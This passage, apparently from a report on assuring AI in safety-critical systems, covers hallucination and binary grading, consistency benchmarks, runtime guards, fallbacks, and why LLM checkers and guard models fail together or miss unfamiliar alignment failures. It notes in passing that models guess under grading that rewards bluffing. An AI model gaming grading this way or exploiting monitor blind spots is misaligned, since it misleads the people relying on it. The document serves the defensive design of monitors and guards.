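rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong labels) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Ordinary training tends to keep *δ* small, so the inequality implies that a base model will produce false statements if it cannot tell them from true ones.

Birthdays show why, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, the labels can be no better than chance, so half will be wrong and the bound on false statements approaches 100%.

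Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Small corrections in their theorem would lower that figure by about two percentage points for a well-calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the data. They are more likely to be wrong about a drug reaction that doctors have described in a single case report.

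Developers then train the base model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading.

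They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answered, so it would do better to decline. In general, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

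This would work only if the model's confidence were accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated but became less so with further training. Their remedy also does nothing about omissions, such as a patient's fall left out of a summary, because these don't involve guessing. But Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and decline all others. It would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a language model.

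Recent models still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, and is the share of those that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. In September 2026 the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the setting in which it reasons most before answering. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 92%. Astra was no less accurate than Sol, which suggests that developers can reduce guessing without making a model less useful.

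A hallucination rate of 51% is a share of the questions a model does not answer correctly, not of all questions. The highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed at about that time was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. A model with that accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate would give a wrong answer to about one question in six. The lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, in its non-reasoning setting. Even a model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, so a buyer has to look at accuracy as well.

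### Right once and right every time

Carchidi argues that a guarantee of performance must cover both accuracy and consistency. Most tests measure accuracy, by asking each question once or by giving the model several chances. Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency on easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

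The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The researchers asked each model every question six times, without search or other tools. From the results they calculated the chance that a model would answer correctly on a single try, and the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

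The five best models of the 18 tested were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they had only an 86% chance of getting all 16 right. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model and effort setting | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 80.5% |
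| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Refusals and unfinished answers count as failures on the exam. If they counted as correct, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 76.9% in the last column. In a clinic, a refusal would often do less harm than a wrong answer.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its 97.8% accuracy on each try would give it 16 correct answers in 16 tries only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question can therefore expose only the errors that a model doesn't make every time.

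A model's settings also affect its reliability. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of getting all 16 right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A hospital that tested a model at one setting and then switched to a cheaper setting would have to test it again.

In some families of similar questions, small changes to a question made a large difference to how often models answered wrongly. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers in total, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic. Testing one version of a question can therefore miss a failure that a close variant would reveal.

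About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its chance of getting all 16 right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. A control-room assistant that reads charts or counts open valves in a photograph would depend on visual perception, the weaker of these skills.

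In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either answered a familiar version of the question, missing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This could matter in medicine, where an unusual detail may be the reason a patient needs different treatment.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Models should make fewer errors on ordinary questions. But most of the models in the final evaluation came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the questions were not chosen to make those models fail.

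People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models did on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people would get all 16 right. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak. An engineer who expects a model to fail on the cases that people find hard may therefore test the wrong ones.

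Professional work is harder and requires many details to be right at once. In the GDP.pdf test, models answer questions about long documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion set by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2%. A model can score this low even if it gets most details right. For example, if each answer had to meet 13 independent criteria, a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 13 in about a third of its answers.

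### Should safety-critical systems exclude these models?

Some safety researchers think that general-purpose AI does not belong in safety-critical systems. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. His argument draws on Leveson's work and on what safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can do, but software has no such physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Building a medical product on somebody else's model also further separates the people who made the software from those who know the clinic. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

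In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues mainly for banning generative AI from weapon control, but extends the ban to any system whose failure can injure or kill. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have facilities for testing in realistic conditions. Cummings notes that military drones went through 30 years of research and development before their first deployment, which gave engineers time to find and correct their weaknesses. Generative AI reached the market after about six years, without a comparable period of testing.

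Much of Cummings's evidence about what models can do is out of date. In one study cited, GPT-4 made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts, and current models are far more capable. The demand for predictability still applies, because nobody can yet say in advance which easy question a leading model will get wrong. Cummings also objects that generative AI can give different outputs for the same input. Removing this variation would make errors easier to reproduce, but a model would still be unsafe if it gave the same wrong answer every time.

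Cummings proposes building physical test ranges where developers can expose systems to rare situations under controlled conditions. This is a response to the objection that models cannot mature without experience of the real world. For example, engineers did not know how often self-driving cars brake for objects that do not exist, known as phantom braking, until they had data from public roads.

Others stop short of a permanent or general ban. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use until researchers have developed suitable tests for specific policing tasks, and to prefer narrow tools where those are adequate. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (GCSP, 2026) calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons but favours strict governance and testing over outright bans. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical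 lens* (2026), Alexander warns that letting generative AI directly control medical treatment or a car could be "extremely dangerous", and expects a long period of research and standard-setting first.

The best reply to the case for exclusion is that a safe system can contain an unreliable component. Dobbe himself gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast is usually tolerable, because new measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a generative model as a source of proposals and leaving the decision to a separate mechanism with explicit limits. It argues that careful instructions to the model are no substitute for this mechanism, because "prompts are not enforceable constraints".

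In the chemical plant, a model might propose new valve settings. A conventional program could calculate the resulting pressure and reject the settings if it exceeded the limit. The plant's safety would then depend on that program, the sensors and the calculation, and nobody would need to know how often the model proposed dangerous settings. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider external checking essential, though they expect that many checks will themselves need AI.

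This reply works well for the valves, because engineers can write down what a safe pressure is, but less well for the discharge summary. A program can catch a recorded allergy, but a checker has to read the whole record and decide what matters to notice that the summary omits an important fall, and that is the work the hospital wanted the model to do. Relins and Birks raise the same difficulty for human reviewers. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest where an error could do serious harm and checking the output is as hard as producing it.

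Even there, the hospital should compare the model with its present practice, because tired doctors also leave things out. It could run the tool for several months without using its summaries, and have reviewers check them and the doctors' summaries for errors without knowing which are which. If the model did better, a ban would leave patients with the worse summaries. The hospital would still have to build checks and monitoring around the tool. Alexander warns that this can take as much effort as developing custom software, and that a use that worked well as a prototype may not be viable.

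## Checks, guards and fallbacks around an AI component

A system can be safer than the AI inside it if something else catches the AI's dangerous outputs before they do harm. Suppose an AI pilot steers a drone towards forbidden airspace on one flight in 100, and a separate device that should turn the drone back fails one time in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates, the drone would enter forbidden airspace about once in a million flights. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 flights without a steering error would support the AI's rate of one in 100, and engineers can assure a simple device by conventional means. But multiplying the rates is only valid if the device is no more likely to fail on flights where the AI goes wrong than on other flights.

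### Outputs that are easy to check

Some outputs, such as mathematical proofs and delivery routes, are hard to produce but easy to check. A lorry driver could make 30 deliveries in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders, but a program can test one proposed route against a map in a fraction of a second, confirming that each road exists, joins the next and has no bridge too low for the lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in such cases it does not matter how the AI arrived at its answer.

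A checker works only if it has a specification, meaning a definition of an acceptable output that it can test with the information it has. The route check shows that the lorry can legally drive the route, but not that the route is the shortest, which is much harder to establish. It also relies on the map, which may not show a lane that closed that morning.

A dose check has similar limits. If a drug's maximum dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, a program will allow a 20-kilogram child up to 300 milligrams and block a tenfold overdose. If a nurse enters the child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program will allow 660 milligrams. It will also accept a suitable dose of the wrong drug. Further rules can close some of these gaps. Habli and colleagues warn that an AI system for treating sepsis might recommend a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already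 high. A rule that compares the recommendation with the latest blood pressure reading could block it.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes between a checker that applies its specification correctly and a specification that captures what the engineers need. In Tan's demonstration, an AI system wrote a program that draws a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt, and conventional software then calculated that the stresses in the spar were within the limits. The procedure still did not record a pass. It referred the question to an engineer because there was too little evidence that the results would stay the same if the software divided the spar into smaller pieces.

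An AI system can also use a checker's error reports to try again until an output passes. This makes the checker's rare mistakes more important. Suppose a model is right on 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If the model were right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

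### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a capable AI controller normally runs a machine, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple, verified backup. The monitor and backup together form a guard, a separate component that checks the AI while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs.

Take a drone that inspects crops inside a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates. Its top speed is 20 metres per second, and its backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The system works as follows:

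1. The AI flies the drone wherever it likes inside the fence.
2. Several times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position and velocity from a conventional navigation system and calculates how much room the backup would need to stop.
3. Just before the drone runs out of that room, the monitor disconnects the AI and the backup brakes.
4. The monitor gives control back to the AI only when the drone is well inside the fence, so that control does not flicker between the two.

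At top speed, the backup needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop the drone. If detection and switching take half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, and if the navigation system can be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to act at least 55 metres from the fence. At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 20 metres. But the AI might accelerate towards the fence during the half-second, which raises the distance to about 26 metres. The monitor has to allow for this because the design doesn't rely on any assumptions about how the AI behaves.

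The claim that the drone stays inside the fence therefore depends on the navigation, the monitor, the backup and the brakes, all of which engineers can assure by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this approach. They also warn that a guard makes a system more complex and can introduce new hazards. For example, a faulty monitor might stop the drone in the path of another aircraft. The geofence also does not protect a farm worker inside it.

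A guard that intervenes abruptly is tolerable only if it rarely has to intervene. Nuclear plants therefore use three layers. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system nudges it back if it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops the plant if that fails. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, but the limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

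### When the guard needs AI too

Unlike the drone's guard, which needs only coordinates, a car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, which nobody knows how to find reliably in camera images without AI.

A self-driving car typically uses AI to build a model of its surroundings, then plans its movements from that model. A conventional program can check whether a planned movement would hit anything in the model. But if the AI has missed a pedestrian, even a carefully verified program will approve a path that would hit them.

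A fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 shows that detecting an object is not enough to prevent a collision. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated several times between "other" and vehicle, then changed to bicycle, "unknown" and bicycle again. It never correctly predicted her path, so a guard that relied on its predictions would have had no warning of the collision.

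One alternative is a simple guard that brakes for any large object ahead, without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt this is enough, because many accidents are not forward collisions. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes did not help at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Such a guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box the car could safely drive over.

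Another option is to give the guard its own sensors and AI, but an easier task. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked motorbike to predict what each will do, whereas the guard can treat both as obstacles and leave space around them. As in a nuclear plant, the guard can have a last resort behind it, in this case an emergency brake. In the cardboard box example, the AI guard could change lanes early enough that the emergency brake never activates. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the AI guard at best weakly assured, so the strong claim must depend on the emergency brake, which covers only some hazards.

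Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A guard could also watch for inputs unlike the training data and slow the car down when it finds one. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. They usually measure it by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one.

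Detectors of unfamiliar inputs vary widely in accuracy. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Among detectors not trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, the best had an average AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. Using detectors to choose which predictions to withhold achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over withholding them at random. By contrast, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.958 for a detector that monitors AI controllers trained by trial and error. It was the best of 15 detectors across six test environments. The paper cautions that an alarm can trigger a fallback but cannot guarantee safety.

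Part of the variation comes from the tests, since a detector that recognises fog may fail to recognise fallen cones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, finds that a detector's performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and that researchers have done little to verify these detectors in safety-critical settings.

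Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms. A detector with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of unfamiliar inputs and raise a false alarm on 10% of familiar ones. If 100 of every 100,000 camera images are unfamiliar, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A car that pulled over at every alarm would stop too often to be useful. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more unfamiliar images.

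These detectors may be more useful alongside other checks. Developers often use guard models to screen a language model's inputs and outputs for safety problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that guard models often miss kinds of failure that were not in their training data. A small guard model combined with a detector of unfamiliar inputs did better than a guard model 20 times its size.

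### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction represents a model's uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Unlike most confidence scores, these sets come with a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose a hospital has a model that diagnoses chest X-rays. The hospital collects *n* X-rays that the model has not seen and whose true diagnoses are known. It gives each one a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then chooses an acceptable error rate, *α*, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as a threshold. For each new patient, the model lists every diagnosis that would score no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is:

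P(true answer in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

With 99 X-rays and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and that the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces longer sets, and a set that contains every possible diagnosis is no use to the doctor, even though it always includes the right one.

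The 90% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99 X-rays. Suppose one in ten patients is bedridden and the rest can stand for their X-ray. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the standing patients and 45% of the bedridden ones, the average is still 90%. A doctor treating a bedridden patient might trust a "90%" set, even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 55% of such patients. The hospital could calculate a separate threshold for bedridden patients, but only if it had enough of their X-rays and knew that the sets' accuracy depended on whether a patient could stand.

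The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because the new patients no longer come from the same population. If half of the patients are bedridden during a bad winter, the sets will contain the true diagnosis only 70% of the time, and the method will not alert the hospital. As Tan notes, such statistical guarantees apply only to one fixed configuration, so the hospital would have to repeat the procedure whenever the supplier changed the model.

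### What formal verification can prove

A test shows how a neural network behaves on one input, while formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, even if the region contains too many inputs to test.

Most leading tools do this by calculating limits. Suppose one part of a network subtracts *b* from *a*. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.2, the result must be between 0.2 and 0.5, so it is positive. A verifier carries such limits through the network layer by layer. If the limits on the final output are too loose to settle the question, the verifier divides the region into smaller ones and tries again. The number of smaller regions can grow very quickly, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

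Some of the most useful proofs concern small neural networks with a few meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set by training) and five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Engineers can therefore state a safety property in terms of these inputs, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

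Specifying what a pedestrian looks like is much harder, so proofs about images usually concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change the answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained to be robust. One classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, was correct on 57.2% of the pictures, with proofs for 35.5%.

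These proofs cover only small variations on particular pictures. In another set of problems in the competition, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Bloomfield and Rushby object that engineers really need accurate perception, not robustness. A robust network that misses a pedestrian in one picture may also miss that pedestrian in slight variations of it.

Tools for verifying neural networks are improving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with 16 sets of problems in its main track. The 2026 contest had 24, with 3,373 problems in total. The winning tool settled 3,164 of these, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (inputs that violate the property). The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the 18 problems about it concerned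 changes to the pixels of particular pictures. The organisers of the object-detection problems replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and the two image transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. None of the networks was a large language model, which can have billions of parameters. One tool, NNV, handles larger networks by using conformal prediction, but its guarantees for them are only probabilistic.

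Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second and had no such errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter less who or what had written the verifier.

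### Two safeguards that fail together

Adding a second safeguard seems to make a system far safer. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a power cut or heavy fog. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They occur in 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance about 0.9 times in a million. Both safeguards therefore fail together on about 51 demands in a million, roughly 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

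When safeguards share a cause of failure, improving them in other ways hardly helps. Adding a third safeguard that fails in the same fog would leave the failure rate at about 50 in a million. Halving the shared causes, for example by adding a sensor that works in fog, would nearly halve that rate.

It is very difficult to show that two safeguards share few enough failures. If each fails once per 1,000 demands, multiplying their failure rates gives one failure per million. But if even about 0.1% of one safeguard's failures were shared with the other, the pair would fail about twice per million demands. To support that 0.1% limit by the 3/*n* rule, engineers would have to observe 3,000 failures of one safeguard and find that the other worked every time. This would take about 3 million demands, as many as testing the pair directly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call the multiplication "simplistic",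 though they still value diversity as one layer of defence and think engineers can justify modest confidence in it.

Using different designs helps only if they fail in different situations. Two vision systems from different companies may both fail to recognise a person lying under a car because neither company's training data included an example.

### One language model checking another

Many developers use a second language model to check the first. The two models may share training data, and they usually read the same text, so developers have good reason to expect common-cause failures.

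In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Agreement between accurate models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though they do not necessarily fail together more often overall, because they also make fewer errors.

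Adding more models does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* models have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be debatable. In a different task, finding software packages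 that use cryptography, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

Models are particularly poor at checking their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing the errors were. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to work through the question again did not fix this, since the model repeated its error or made a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

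Developers therefore have to test a checker on the generating model's own errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes dividing the share of these errors that the checker misses by the share it misses of errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the model and the checker tend to fail together. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one discharge summary in 100, and a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 71% of the model's own. About seven dangerous summaries in 1,000 will get through, rather than the one that the planted errors would suggest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that stronger models produce errors that are harder to detect, so the hospital should repeat the test when it changes either the generating model or the checker.

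Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, but they still can. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) compared automatically generated tests with a model's reasoning as ways of choosing between AI-written chip designs. Both methods chose a wrong design in the same 16.1% of cases, compared with the 9.4% expected if their failures were independent. If each check failed equally often, this implies that about 40% of their failures had a shared cause. Some of the problems were hard, and others had ambiguous instructions that led both checks to the wrong design. Two safeguards that each failed once in 1,000 demands, with 40% of failures shared, would fail together about 400 times as often as independence predicts. However, nobody has shown that the proportion of shared failures would be the same when failures are this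 rare.

A second model can still remove many errors, especially if it answers a narrower question or has better information. Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances by having a model identify a visible difference between two possible answers, then look for that difference without knowing which answer it had given. A conventional check, such as the one against the allergy list, is better where one exists, because it does not depend on how either model interprets the notes.

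### Fallbacks

Catching a dangerous output is only useful if the system can do something safer instead. A fallback is the simpler behaviour or safe state that a system moves to when it cannot rely on its AI.

Often the system can stop safely. A train can halt because signals keep other trains away from it, and a factory robot can freeze if its arm is not pressing on anyone. A hospital can discard an AI-written summary and ask a doctor to write one. But stopping may be safe only for a while. An insulin pump can pause briefly, but the patient's blood sugar will rise if the pump stays off. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, as the Fukushima accident showed.

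Other systems have to keep working. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to control the aircraft until it lands, perhaps hours later. A small drone has more options: it can hover until its battery runs low, fly home if it can navigate there, or land where it is if nobody is underneath.

In robotic surgery, the safe response to an AI failure can change within seconds. A robot that has not yet touched the patient can withdraw its instruments. If it is holding a bleeding vessel closed, letting go could be fatal, and pulling back could tear the tissue. It may have to hold still with the same force until a surgeon takes over, which works only if a surgeon is ready. The designers have to define a fallback for each stage of the operation, and the robot has to detect the current stage without relying on the AI that has just failed.

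On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) and braking gently, losing 3 metres per second each second, needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. To reach the shoulder, it also has to steer across traffic. The car therefore needs to perceive its surroundings for at least ten seconds after it detects that its perception may be unreliable. Engineers can give it a second, simpler set of sensors for this, and have it continually update an escape path so that one is ready when the main system fails. If there is no shoulder, the best option may be to continue slowly to the next exit.

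The fallback can also do harm if the system wrongly identifies what happened, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. Staying stopped would have been safer in that case, but on a freeway with moving traffic it could cause another crash.

A single cause can also trigger many fallbacks at once. One robotaxi that stops in the street is a nuisance, but many stopping together can overwhelm a company's remote staff, as appears to have happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the city has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Testing the fallback on one car at a time will not show what happens when many cars use it at once.

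## Assuring the model or assuring the system

A guard lets engineers build a safe system around an AI component they do not trust. Many AI developers instead put most of their effort into trying to make the component itself trustworthy. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) calls the developers' aim "safe AI" and the engineers' aim "safe use of AI".

The choice between safe AI and safe use of AI largely decides who has to produce the evidence. To rely on safe AI, a company needs the model's developer to show how the model behaves. If it relies on safe use instead, it has to show that its own car or chemical plant stays safe however the model behaves.

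### Safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen describe how engineers could add AI to a chemical plant that has a conventional controller and an independent safety system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. The engineers would use a form of runtime assurance, with the old controller as the backup and the shutdown system as a last resort. The AI's mistakes would then mostly reduce production. The AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant, because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI behaves.

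The engineers still have to show that the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown system, and they have to track how often the plant needs it. If the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one demand a year, the system will fail about once in 1,000 years. If the AI caused ten demands a year, the system would fail about once a century. Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary shutdowns mainly as a reliability problem, but a monitor that keeps them rare also makes the plant safer.

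Bloomfield and Rushby want this approach to be the norm. They call aligning opaque models (training them to behave as people intend) an "intractable problem", and think using them safely is difficult but more tractable. Aviation already works in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately. Whether a program is dangerous depends on what it does in a particular aircraft.

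Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that using AI safely means giving up some of its benefits. A monitor that checks the AI's outputs rejects any that break its rules, including some that are better than a conventional controller's. If the AI finds a safe way to run a reactor hotter than the rules allow, the monitor will still block it. Engineers can keep more of the benefits by monitoring the state of the plant and intervening only at the last moment, provided that the state changes slowly enough.

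A more serious weakness is that some systems contain little besides the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range from cars, in which AI may only perceive the surroundings, to products that consist of a language model and some instructions. Checks on such products will often need AI too, as checking discharge summaries for omissions does, so a hospital would again have to ask how far it can trust a model.

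### Safe AI

If no outside check can recognise a bad output, only a better model can reduce the number of bad outputs that reach people. Improving a model also helps every system that uses it, while a guard protects only one. These are good reasons to work on safe AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call better models "welcome and necessary".

Critics object that training and testing cannot provide strong assurance for a model whose workings engineers do not understand, so developers can make a model much safer without being able to say how safe it is.

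*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a way round this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

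For an AI that controls a chemical plant, the world model would contain equations for how pressure responds to the valves. The specification might require the yearly chance of dangerous pressure to stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's choices satisfy this limit in every situation the equations allow, including those that nobody has tested.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Suppose the engineers have their proof but are only 99% confident that the equations cover everything that matters. In the worst case, something the equations leave out, such as a contaminated batch of chemicals, would be certain to cause an accident. The engineers could then claim only that the yearly risk is below about 1%, which is 10,000 times the figure they proved.

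The method may still work in a complex world, because a world model can allow for uncertainty, for example by including any reaction speed between two limits. Wider limits make the model more likely to cover the real plant, but they make the proof harder and may force the AI to run the plant more cautiously.

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a different objection, that Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps they identify in engineering critical systems: describing the environment, writing the safety specification and verifying the system against it. It leaves out hazard analysis, the overall assurance case, and the check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these the most important steps and the ones most likely to go wrong.

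They support this with aviation's record. By their account, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify software against its requirements, and the failures came from the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and the designers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single sensor failing. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

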